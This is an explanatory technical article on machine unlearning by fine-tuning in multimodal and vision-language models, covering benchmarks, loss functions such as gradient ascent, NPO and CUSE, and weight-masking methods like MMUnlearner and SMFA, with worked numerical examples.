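# Unlearning by fine-tuning in multimodal models: what it suppresses, what it damages and what remains

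## What it means to make a multimodal model forget

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer reflects some of its training data, without retraining it from scratch. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Researchers often interpret that right as also covering models trained on the data, although Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this reading is open to dispute. They also describe how the goal widened once models began to generate text and pictures. People now propose unlearning to deal with copyrighted characters and dangerous instructions too.

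A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, most often images and text. Its developers may want it to stop naming a private person from a photograph, drawing a cartoon character or answering a harmful question about a picture. They usually try to do this with a short extra round of training.

### The models

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It usually has three parts. The vision encoder divides a picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch shows. The projector converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the user's question and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL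 as joining the language model's input like the vectors for any other token.

The parts differ greatly in size. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that unlearning researchers still use widely, takes pictures 336 pixels square and cuts them into 576 patches. Its projector has two layers, which widen each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, according to *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). The projector therefore has about 21 million weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network, compared with 7 billion in the language model. Newer systems keep the same plan. The developers of Qwen3.5 trained it on text, images and video together instead of adding vision to a finished text model, but according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), a vision encoder still turns pictures into tokens that enter the stream of text.

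Some models match images to captions but don't generate text. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Training moves an image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To score a match, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder, so it inherits whatever that encoder learned about faces or landmarks from captioned pictures.

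Image generators that turn text prompts into pictures are now usually diffusion models. Developers train such a model by adding a known amount of random noise to a picture and having the network predict that noise from the noisy picture $x_t$, the caption $c$ and the noise level $t$. The training error is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps, using the prompt to guide every prediction. Making the model forget a character means changing what it predicts when prompted for that character.

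### Loss, gradient and fine-tuning

The loss is a number that states how wrong a model's outputs are on a set of examples. For a vision-language model it is usually the average negative log-probability of the correct answer's tokens:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(v,q,a)\in S}\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{j} -\log p_\theta(a_j \mid v, q, a_{<j})$$

Here $S$ is the set of examples, $v$ the image, $q$ the question, $a$ the answer, and $\theta$ all the weights. A token that the model gives probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the inner sum, and a token at probability 0.5 adds about 0.69.

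For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Ordinary training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples. Because it starts from the existing weights, it takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original training.

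LoRA reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving each large weight matrix $W$ fixed and training two thin matrices whose product it adds to $W$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner width of 8, it trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, call LoRA common practice in multimodal unlearning and warn that updates to the full model may behave differently. Until a developer merges the added matrices into the original weights, anyone who removes those matrices gets the old model back.

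### The formal task

In their survey *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, Sarwar, Dipta and colleagues (2026) define unlearning as approximating a model trained without the data to be forgotten. A training procedure $A$ turns a dataset $D$ into the original model $M_o = A(D)$. Part of the data, the forget set $D_f$, is then marked for deletion, which leaves the retained data $D_r = D \setminus D_f$. The ideal result is the model that the same procedure would have produced from the retained data alone, $M_r = A(D_r)$. An unlearning method $U$ starts from $M_o$ and must produce a model $M_u$ as close as possible to $M_r$.

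Training involves chance, so a formal comparison has to cover the range of models that each procedure might produce. A common criterion, which comes from the privacy literature, requires for every possible outcome $R$ that

$$P[M_r \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} P[M_u \in R] + \delta$$

and that the same holds with the two models exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no outcome may be more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. With both numbers at zero, the match is exact. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write that developers of large models can rarely attain an exact match. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that at least aim at the retrained model.

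Most fine-tuning methods work towards something simpler. They minimise a sum of two terms, which Sarwar and colleagues also give as the general pattern:

$$J(\theta) = \ell_f(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

The term $\ell_f$ is computed on the forget set and is low when the model fails to give the targeted output. The term $\ell_r$ is computed on the retain set and is low when the model still performs well there, and $\lambda$ balances the two. For a vision-language model, each example is an image, a question and an answer, with no image if the question is text only. The retain set is usually a limited sample of what the model should keep, because repeating all of the original training is not feasible. Since the sum does not include the retrained model $M_r$, a method can reach a low value of $J$ and still end up far from the ideal.

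The ideal, retraining without the data to be forgotten, is too expensive for large models. Bogen and colleagues note that retraining discards the earlier training, and that thousands of people might request deletion at different times. A company could handle requests in batches, but it would still have to retrain repeatedly. Some training procedures make later deletion cheaper, but developers have to adopt them before training begins, so they don't help with existing models.

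Retraining is an ideal for deleting data, but it doesn't guarantee that the new model will stop producing the unwanted content. If a developer deletes every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man and trains again, the data may still include photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man for Halloween, and the new model may still draw something very like the character.

### Suppression and removal

A model shows suppression when it no longer gives the targeted output in response to the kinds of request that someone has tested. Removal is the stronger condition that the model no longer holds the information that would let it give that output. (Bogen and colleagues use "removal" a little differently, for taking out the effect of particular training examples.)

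Ilse Marrow is an invented harbour surveyor in an invented town, Port Calder, and her brother Tobias is a glassblower. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on her portrait and profile, then try to make it forget her occupation. A user can ask what Ilse Marrow does for a living, upload a new photograph of her and ask what this woman does, or ask what the glassblower Tobias Marrow's sister does. If the update taught the model only to decline the question that contains her name, the other two may still bring out the answer. In that case the model still holds the fact, and the update has suppressed only one route to it. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a name, a face and a location can each lead to the same individual.

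Blocking all three routes would not establish removal, because the information might remain in the model's internal vectors without reaching the answer. A test of answers alone cannot detect this, as *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang and Lee, 2026) argues for image classifiers.

Unlearning in a multimodal model also requires deciding exactly what to remove. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, reason that a user who uploads a portrait has already seen the face, so stopping the model from describing it gains nothing. By their definition, the model should still describe hair and expression and forget only the private facts associated with the picture. Cheng and Amiri (2023), in *MultiDelete for Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, an early work on models that relate images to text, likewise aimed to break the link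 between a picture and its text while preserving what the model had learned about each. For Ilse Marrow, breaking that link would stop the model from answering from her photograph, but it could still associate her occupation with her name. Whether that counts as success depends on what her deletion request was for.

### How researchers test forgetting

To measure whether a model has forgotten a fact, researchers must first know that it had learned it. Private details are rare in web-scale training data, and outsiders seldom know which ones a model picked up. Many researchers therefore invent people, fine-tune a model on their profiles until it can answer questions about them, and then try to remove part of what it learned. TOFU, a text-only benchmark with fictitious authors, established this design. The design also makes it practical to compare the unlearned model with the ideal, a model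 retrained without the forget set, because only the fine-tuning has to be repeated. Yoon and colleagues credit TOFU with making this comparison and observe that several later studies using the benchmark omitted it.

Two benchmarks from 2024 applied this design to vision-language models. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, created 500 fictitious people with computer-generated portraits and wrote 14 questions about each, seven with the image and seven in text alone. The forget set holds 25, 50 or 75 of these people (5, 10 or 15 per cent), and the rest form the retain set. A test set repeats the forgotten profiles with reworded questions and with portraits altered in pose and angle. Another set, of 153 real celebrities who play no part in the fine-tuning, tests whether the update has damaged what the model learned in its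 original training. *CUSE* (2026), an unlearning method, still reports results on MLLMU-Bench.

FIUBench, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, pairs 400 synthetic faces with invented private records, including health and criminal histories, and has 20 questions for each face. The forget set is 5 per cent of the faces, or 20 people. Before injecting these records, the researchers asked an unmodified LLaVA model the questions for 100 of the faces, and 3.4 per cent of the private keywords appeared in its answers. Because a model can get a few details right without having seen the records, a forgetting score above zero does not necessarily mean that it has retained them.

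The alternative is to target real people and things that the model already recognises. Chew and colleagues did this in GEMMU, a benchmark of 139 concepts drawn from people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, with separate images for unlearning and testing. Six of the eight earlier benchmarks in their comparison relied on injected knowledge. They suspect that this is easier to undo than knowledge from the original training.

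Whatever the target, researchers usually report three measures. Forgetting is the model's score on the forget set, where lower is better. Retention is its score on the retain set, which should not change. General ability is its score on standard tests unrelated to the deletion. Liu and colleagues used MMMU, which tests reasoning about images, and Ma and colleagues used POPE, which checks whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture. Many of these scores are accuracy. For free-form answers, a common choice is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer appears in the same order in the model's answer. For image generators, researchers count how often a classifier still finds the target in the pictures and check the quality of pictures made from other prompts.

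A lower forgetting score is not always better. A model never trained on data about Ilse Marrow would still guess her occupation correctly now and then, and about a quarter of the time on a multiple-choice question with four options. Yoon and colleagues point out that a blanket refusal can push the score towards zero and so move the model away from the retrained ideal.

Most of this work concerns still images and text. Sarwar and colleagues found studies on making speech models forget a speaker, music generators drop licensed material and video generators suppress a concept, but describe audio and video unlearning as "comparatively underexplored".

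### Three views of what fine-tuning achieves

Optimists about selective forgetting think a well-designed update can remove a chosen target and leave the model's other abilities almost intact. Pragmatists think it is enough for the model to stop producing the unwanted output, whatever its weights still contain. Sceptics think fine-tuning leaves most of the knowledge in the model and only makes it harder to elicit.

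## The case for selective forgetting: the loss functions

People who design unlearning methods generally think that a well-chosen loss can make one set of answers unlikely and hold the rest in place. Their argument in principle is geometric. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the model's ordinary loss on the forget set and $g_r$ the gradient on the retain set. Each is a list with one number for every weight. A small change $d$ to the weights raises the forget-set loss if $g_f \cdot d$ is positive, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The change does no harm to the retain set if $g_r \cdot d$ is zero or negative. Some change meets both conditions unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, which is unlikely with billions of weights. When they partly overlap, subtracting the overlap is enough:

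$$d = g_f - \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{g_r\cdot g_r}\, g_r$$

If the gradients are 60 degrees apart, this change raises the forget-set loss three quarters as much as following $g_f$ alone would, and leaves the retain-set loss unchanged to first order.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, make a similar argument for text-only models. They also tracked such dot products while training Meta's Llama-2-7B to forget, and every forgetting loss they tested still did some harm to performance on the other data. The geometric argument covers only one small step, so a method has to find a safe direction at every step. It also concerns the average over the retain set, which can hold steady while one skill gets worse.

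In the formulas below, $x$ stands for an image and a question together, $a$ for the answer in the training data, $\theta$ for the current weights and $\theta_0$ for the original ones. $\mathbb{E}_f$ is the average over the forget set and $\mathbb{E}_r$ the average over the retain set. Training minimizes each formula.

### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training minimises the negative log-probability of the correct answer. Gradient ascent drops the minus sign:

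$$\ell_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_f[\log p_\theta(a \mid x)]$$

Running training backwards on some examples is meant to undo what the model learned from them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this works only briefly. When they trained Llama-2-7B to forget two of TOFU's 200 fictitious authors, it came closest to a retrained model after six training steps, then quickly got worse and, in longer runs, ended up producing gibberish.

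The reason lies in how a language model produces probabilities. It first gives every token $w$ in its vocabulary a score $z_w$, and then converts the scores:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Gradient ascent pulls an answer token's score down more strongly as the token becomes less likely, so the pull is strongest when there is almost nothing left to forget. For a token with probability $p$, the strength of the pull is the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to that token's own score, which is $1-p$. Suppose that a model shown Ilse Marrow's portrait and asked about her work gives the token "surveyor" a probability of 0.9. The pull is 0.10 at first, then grows to 0.50 when the probability has fallen to 0.5 and to 0.99 when it has fallen to 0.01.

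Ordinary training pushes the answer's score up with the same strength, $1-p$, so the push fades as the answer becomes nearly certain, and training settles down. Gradient ascent does not settle, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Once the token is very unlikely, every further step lowers its score by almost the same amount. Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple classifier that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps.

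The extra updates don't help the model forget, and they damage other answers that depend on the same weights. Wang and colleagues ran gradient ascent for about 60 steps and found that the harm to other data was about as large as the effect on the forget set. Most of that harm came between steps 20 and 40. Stopping early helps, but Zhang and colleagues observed no regular pattern in when to stop.

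The formula also doesn't specify what the model should answer instead. Its gradient raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most, whatever it is. In an example from the paper on *CUSE*, a model should forget that a fictitious person is a wildlife biologist. After gradient ascent, the model gave that person's profession as "Universidad de Buenos Aires". It gave the same answer when asked which city someone from the retain set lives in.

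### Holding the retain set in place

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$J_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_f[\log p_\theta(a \mid x)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_r[\log p_\theta(a \mid x)]$$

Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025) write in *MMUNLEARNER* that the two terms conflict and make training unstable. The terms' pulls on individual tokens help explain why. When a retained answer has probability 0.99, the retain term pulls it up with a strength of only 0.01, while the forget term pulls on a forgotten token at probability 0.01 with a strength of 0.99. With $\lambda = 1$, the retain term becomes comparably strong only after the retained answer has lost most of its probability.

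Gradient difference moves the weights along $g_f - \lambda g_r$, which is the harmless direction described at the start of this section exactly when $\lambda$ equals $(g_f\cdot g_r)/(g_r\cdot g_r)$. Developers usually fix $\lambda$ in advance, but the required value changes at every step. It can be very large when unlearning begins, because the original model already fits the retain set and $g_r$ is small. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent still collapsed when they added a retain term.

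A KL penalty holds the model to its own earlier behaviour instead of to the answers in the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. The penalty compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original at each position $j$ of a retained answer:

$$\ell_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\sum_j \sum_w p_\theta(w \mid x, a_{<j}) \log \frac{p_\theta(w \mid x, a_{<j})}{p_{\theta_0}(w \mid x, a_{<j})}\Big]$$

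Suppose the original model, when asked where a person in the retain set lives, gives Berlin a probability of 0.6 and Hamburg 0.3. Ordinary training on the correct answer would push Berlin towards 1. The KL penalty keeps both probabilities where they were, so it preserves the model's uncertainty and mistakes as well as its knowledge. The penalty and its gradient start at zero, so it has no effect until the model's outputs begin to change. When Wang and colleagues combined it with NPO, it protected other data more strongly than ordinary retain-set training did.

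Both terms protect only what the retain set represents, and neither affects what the model should answer about Ilse Marrow. They also require a retain set, but Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) assume in *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* that a developer handling a real request has only the model and the examples to forget.

### Negative preference optimization

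Zhang and colleagues designed NPO to stop the runaway in the forget term itself. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train chatbots on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. An unlearning request supplies a rejected answer but no preferred one, so they removed the preferred half of the formula. What remains depends on the ratio $r$ between the answer's current probability and its original probability:

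$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{b}\,\mathbb{E}_f\big[\log(1 + r^b)\big], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(a \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(a \mid x)}$$

This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2r^b}{1+r^b}$$

At the start, $r = 1$, so $W = 1$ and NPO is identical to gradient ascent. The weight then shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. For the one-token answer "surveyor", with an original probability of 0.9 and $b = 1$, the pulls compare as follows.

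| Probability of "surveyor" | Pull under gradient ascent | Ratio $r$ | NPO weight $W$ | Pull under NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.02 |

As the probability falls, NPO's pull rises to a peak of about 0.37 at a probability near 0.41, then shrinks towards zero. At a probability of 0.01, gradient ascent's pull is about 45 times as strong as NPO's.

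The setting $b$ controls how quickly the weight shrinks. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses 0.9 for vision-language models, which makes the last pull in the table about 0.03. With $b = 0.1$, that pull would be 0.77, and as $b$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Even with a sensible $b$, the model keeps drifting from its original weights, but slowly. In Zhang and colleagues' simple classifier, the distance grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each tenfold increase in steps eventually adds only a fixed amount.

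Real answers are longer than one token, and $r$ is the ratio for the whole answer. If the probability of each token in a ten-token answer falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the ratio is $(0.8/0.9)^{10}$, or about 0.31, and the weight is 0.47. NPO has then lost more than half its strength, even though each correct token, at 0.8, is still by far the model's most likely choice. Wang and colleagues therefore computed a separate ratio and weight for each token. They also tried multiplying each token's gradient by its current probability raised to a chosen power, which is simpler and needs no copy of the original model. With a power of 1, the pull on "surveyor" would be 0.09 at the start and 0.01 at the end.

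*Simplicity Prevails* (2025) criticises the comparison with the original model more generally. It argues that this comparison makes NPO distribute its optimisation unevenly across easy and hard examples, and that the weight does little to restrain early training, when $r$ is close to 1 for every example.

Papers also differ on which model NPO should use as its reference. Zhang and colleagues use the model before unlearning, but Huo and colleagues describe the reference as a model fine-tuned only on the retain set. If such a model gave "surveyor" a probability of 0.05, $r$ would start at 18 and the weight at 1.9 instead of 1, and the weight would fall to 1 only when the current model's probability also reached 0.05. That version would push the probability down harder and for longer, and it would need the retrained model that unlearning is supposed to replace.

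Like gradient ascent, NPO does not specify a replacement answer. In the *CUSE* paper's example, the wildlife biologist became an environmental scientist, a fluent answer that is wrong but close to the truth. The retain term seems to influence the replacement. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2, the model kept more of its abilities and behaved more like the retrained model on the forgotten authors. Raising the weight from 2 to 5 reduced the resemblance. They suggest that the retain term preserves the usual sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts, so the model writes a normal sentence with a wrong detail.

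### Refusals, frozen teachers and random vectors

Refusal training does specify the reply. It replaces each answer in the forget set with a new one, $\tilde a$, such as "I don't know", and then trains in the ordinary way:

$$\ell_{\text{refuse}} = -\mathbb{E}_f[\log p_\theta(\tilde a \mid x)]$$

The gradient towards the refusal shrinks as the refusal becomes likely, so training does not diverge. But the loss formula does not include the original answer, which loses probability only because the refusal replaces it at the start of the reply. Nothing directly lowers the probability of the words that would have followed. Wang and colleagues found that training on replacement answers weakened the original ones only in the early steps and might later have strengthened them. For Llama-2-7B with 1 per cent of TOFU to forget, their measure of how much targeted knowledge remained in the weights rose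 slightly, from 0.80 to 0.84.

Refusal training also doesn't specify which questions the model should still answer. Zhang and colleagues saw models trained this way answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions. A DPO version, which Cai and colleagues also tested, treats the refusal as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one, so it explicitly lowers the probability of the original answer. The model must still learn from the examples when to refuse.

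SCRUB uses a frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, for both halves of the task. The model being trained, the student, should depart from the teacher on the forget set and match it on the retain set. If $K_f$ and $K_r$ are the average KL divergences between student and teacher on the two sets, the core of the loss is

$$J_{\text{SCRUB}} = -K_f + \lambda K_r$$

Zhang and colleagues describe text-only methods that use the same pair of terms, and their experiments give a reason to doubt the first, $-K_f$. Under gradient ascent, $K_f$ grew explosively as the model collapsed, while under NPO it levelled off at a moderate value and the model stayed fluent. They concluded that a larger distance is not necessarily better. Because $-K_f$ has no lower limit and rewards any departure from the teacher, it favours a student that can no longer form a sentence about Ilse Marrow over one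 that gives her the wrong job.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the model's internal vectors instead of its answers. Let $h_\theta$ be the vector that a chosen layer of the language model produces at each position of a forget-set answer, $n$ the number of positions, $u$ a random vector and $c$ a number that sets its length. The forget term is

$$\ell_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_f\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \big\lVert h_\theta(x, a_{<j}) - c\,u \big\rVert^2\Big]$$

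A companion term keeps the vectors for retained examples near their original values. The forget term reaches zero when every forget-set vector equals $c\,u$. The later layers then turn this meaningless vector into words, but the formula does not determine which words. The developer must also choose the layer and the value of $c$. When Wang and colleagues tried layers 11, 22 and 33 of Llama-2-7B, layer 22 worked best, and a badly chosen $c$ could work against forgetting.

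### Which words depend on the picture

All these losses came from work on text models or classifiers, and the usual versions treat every token of an answer alike. This is a particular problem for answers about pictures, because most of their tokens are grammar or plain description and only a few depend on who or what the picture shows. *CUSE* estimates from a preliminary analysis that about 20 per cent of generated tokens are highly sensitive to the target.

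Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Forget the Token and Pixel*, tracked each token while applying gradient ascent to the sentence "The main person depicted in this picture is President Donald Trump." Their model split the sentence into 14 tokens, including the full stop and the end marker, and only two of them make up his name. Gradient ascent lowered the probabilities of "The" and "main" along with those of the name, and the model ended up repeating "The The The".

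Their remedy is to apply gradient ascent only to the tokens that express the concept and ordinary training to the rest of the same sentence. If $C$ is the set of positions of the concept tokens, the loss is

$$J_{\text{FTTP}} = \mathbb{E}_f\Big[\sum_{j\in C}\log p_\theta(a_j \mid x, a_{<j}) \;-\; \sum_{j\notin C}\log p_\theta(a_j \mid x, a_{<j})\Big]$$

The rest of the sentence serves as the retain set, so the method needs no other data. It uses one to five examples and about 20 training steps. Under gradient ascent, the loss on the concept tokens can still grow without limit, so it is important to keep training short. Li and colleagues apply the same idea to regions of a picture in image generators.

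Someone must also decide which tokens belong in $C$. A name is easy to mark, but in an answer such as "She measures the depth of the harbour for the port authority", nearly every word helps reveal Ilse Marrow's job.

The formula fixes the words around the name but not what should replace it. After training, the model answered that the man in the picture was President Obama. The surrounding words probably contributed to this, because if the model still tends to write "is President", it is likely to continue with another president's name. Shown a picture of Harry Potter, the model said that the man with the lightning-shaped scar was not a wizard. Li and colleagues count this ability to make up fluent replies as a strength of their method. For a deletion request it is a drawback, since the model may now make false statements about real people.

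Cai and colleagues use pictures to find the important tokens automatically. In their example, the model should forget that a person was born in Copenhagen, a name it writes as three tokens, "C", "open" and "hagen". Ordinary gradient ascent damaged the wrong part of the answer, which began "This am" but tended to keep "C" and "open".

Cai and colleagues then asked the original model the same question with photographs of nine unrelated people and averaged the predictions. The average probability stayed high for "person was born in", because those words fit anyone, but dropped for "C" and "open". It was high again for "hagen", since little else can follow those two tokens.

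Call the averaged prediction for token $w$ at position $j$ $R_j(w)$. Their loss, named ViKeR, combines gradient ascent with a KL term that draws the model towards this average:

$$J_{\text{ViKeR}} = \mathbb{E}_f\Big[\sum_j \log p_\theta(a_j \mid x, a_{<j}) + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(R_j \,\Vert\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, a_{<j})\big)\Big]$$

This loss has the same gradient as gradient ascent, except that the correct token has a weight of $1 - \lambda R_j(a_j)$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a grammatical token with an average probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.11, while a revealing token with an average probability of 0.05 has a weight of 0.96, so the update concentrates on the revealing token. Every other token has a weight of $-\lambda R_j(w)$, which raises the probability of the birthplaces that the model would guess for strangers.

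Of the losses described so far, this one comes closest to producing a natural replacement answer, because a model that had never seen the person would also have to guess. But ViKeR does not stop when the model matches the average. It protects the grammar from gradient ascent, but for a revealing token the weight $1-\lambda R_j(a_j)$ stays well above zero however unlikely the token becomes, so the loss still has no lower limit.

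### Training towards a chosen reply

Another approach replaces gradient ascent with training the model to imitate an example of the desired behaviour. The frozen original model can act as the teacher and supply this example if developers change its input. The model being trained, the student, receives the original picture and question and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. With the usual form of KL divergence for this, the gradient on each token's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the teacher gives "surveyor" a probability of 0.01 and the student gives it 0.9, the gradient is 0.89 and training lowers the token's score. When the student's probability reaches 0.01, the gradient is zero and training stops lowering it.

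Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, first tried instructing a LLaVA model not to reveal private information. It still revealed a good deal when it could see the person. The ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap between its free-form answers and the correct ones, fell only from 0.57 to 0.46. Adding noise to the image alone lowered the score to 0.38, and combining noise with the instruction lowered it to 0.11. They used the combination as the teacher for the forget set and added a KL penalty for the retain set.

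The quality of the result depends on the teacher, which did better on some kinds of question than others. On multiple-choice questions, it picked the right answer 35 per cent of the time with both noise and instruction, but only 14 per cent with noise alone.

*CUSE* combines a chosen reply with token weights. The student first writes its own answer to a forget-set question, so that training corrects what the model would currently output. The method then asks how much each token $y_t$ of that answer depends on the target. It prepares a counterfactual input by replacing the face with one of a similar-looking person, or by replacing the name in the question. The frozen original model scores the same answer under the real input $x$ and the counterfactual input $x'$:

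$$\Delta_t = \log \frac{p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})}$$

A large positive value marks a token that the model writes because of this particular person. *CUSE* converts the value into a sensitivity $a_t$ between 0 and 1, weights the token by $1+\gamma a_t$ with $\gamma = 2$, and rescales the weights to average 1 over the answer. In a ten-token answer with two fully sensitive tokens and eight insensitive ones, the sensitive tokens each have a weight of 2.14 and the others 0.71.

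The counterfactual inputs set only these weights. They do not supply an alternative answer for the student to learn. The training target comes from the frozen model after it has received a reference reply and instructions not to provide, confirm, deny, guess or replace the private detail. The forget term, with $T$ as the length of the student's answer and $c_f$ as these extra instructions, is

$$\ell_{\text{CUSE}} = \mathbb{E}_f\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat w_t\, \text{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, c_f, y_{<t}) \,\Vert\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

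where $\hat w_t$ is the rescaled weight. A matching term for the retain set uses instructions to repeat the correct answer accurately. After training, the model declined to give the wildlife biologist's profession.

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, using LLaVA-1.5 and the smallest forget set in MLLMU-Bench. Before unlearning, the model answered 59.2 per cent of the forget-set multiple-choice questions correctly, and the full method reduced this to 11.2 per cent. Accuracy fell only to 24 per cent when all tokens had equal weight, and only to 57 per cent when fixed training answers replaced the student's own. Training on the student's own answers therefore mattered most. In this test the token weights mainly strengthened forgetting. They are meant to spare what the model should keep, but retain-set accuracy was almost the same with them (60.5 per cent) as without them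 (59.7 per cent).

*CUSE* requires developers to specify more than the other losses do. They must write suitable instructions for each kind of task, make counterfactual pictures that change the identity and little else, and choose the reply. By choosing a refusal, the researchers stopped aiming to match a retrained model. With 10 per cent of MLLMU-Bench's people to forget, *CUSE* lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on the multiple-choice questions to 13.6 per cent, below the 25.2 per cent that Cai and colleagues measured on the same task for a LLaVA model that had never seen the profiles and could only guess.

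## The case for selective forgetting: choosing which weights to change

The losses in the previous section define what an update should achieve, but most of them can change any weight in the model. Optimists about selective forgetting also argue that an update does less damage if it changes only the weights, layers or directions that matter for the target. Some methods mask individual weights, while others restrict the direction of the change or confine it to one part of the model.

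### Masking individual weights

MMUnlearner, the method of Huo and colleagues, aims to make the model forget a face but keep what it knows about the person in text. The method first measures how much each weight matters to two collections of examples. The target collection $T$ contains questions about pictures of the people to be forgotten. The preserved collection $P$ contains text-only questions about the same people, and both picture and text questions about everyone else. The measure is the square of the gradient in the original model, and a weight $\theta_i$ is open to forgetting if

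$$\frac{(\partial L_T/\partial \theta_i)^2}{(\partial L_P/\partial \theta_i)^2} \ge 1$$

Gradient ascent on the forget set then changes only the weights that pass this test, while ordinary training on the retain set can change all of them. A weight with a gradient of 0.3 on $T$ and 0.2 on $P$ has a ratio of 0.09 to 0.04, or 2.25, so it passes. A weight with gradients of 0.1 and 0.2 has a ratio of 0.25 and fails. The weight that passes still matters to the preserved examples, though less than to the target. The cut-off at 1 treats a weight that matters only to the target the same as one that matters a lot to both collections, as long as its gradient on $T$ is at least as large as on $P$.

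Huo and colleagues tested the method on the multiple-choice questions in MLLMU-Bench. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on pictures of the forgotten people fell from 45.8 to 31.2 per cent. Gradient difference, the best of the unmasked methods, lowered it only to 40.0. Accuracy on pictures of retained people fell only from 45.2 to 44.2. Text-only accuracy on the forgotten people, which should have stayed the same, fell from 38.4 to 34.2. With Qwen2-VL-7B, the method left accuracy on retained people at 56.0 per cent but lowered accuracy on forgotten people only from 55.2 to 44.0, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On CLEAR, a benchmark that adds faces to TOFU's fictitious authors, LLaVA's accuracy fell further on both groups, from 63.3 to 36.2 per cent on the forgotten people and from 54.0 to 46.6 on the retained ones.

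Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, compare finished weight changes instead of gradients. They call their method SMFA, for sculpted memory forgetting adapter. They first fine-tune the model to refuse forget-set questions, with a few retained examples mixed in, and record the change in every weight, $F$. They also fine-tune the original model on the retained examples alone and record that change, $R$. Then they set an entry of $F$ to zero if it has the opposite sign to the same entry of $R$ and is also much larger:

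$$F_i R_i < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad |F_i| > k\rho\,|R_i|, \qquad \rho = \frac{\lVert F\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert}$$

The factor $\rho$ corrects for the difference in overall size between the two changes. The experiments use $k = 5$. Finally, the method adds what is left of $F$ to the original weights, using $R$ only to build the mask.

If $\rho$ is 2, the mask can remove an entry of $F$ only if it is more than ten times as large in magnitude as its counterpart in $R$. When $R_i$ is −0.001, the mask removes a refusal change of 0.02 but keeps one of 0.008. When $R_i$ is +0.001, it keeps both, because the two kinds of training move the weight in the same direction.

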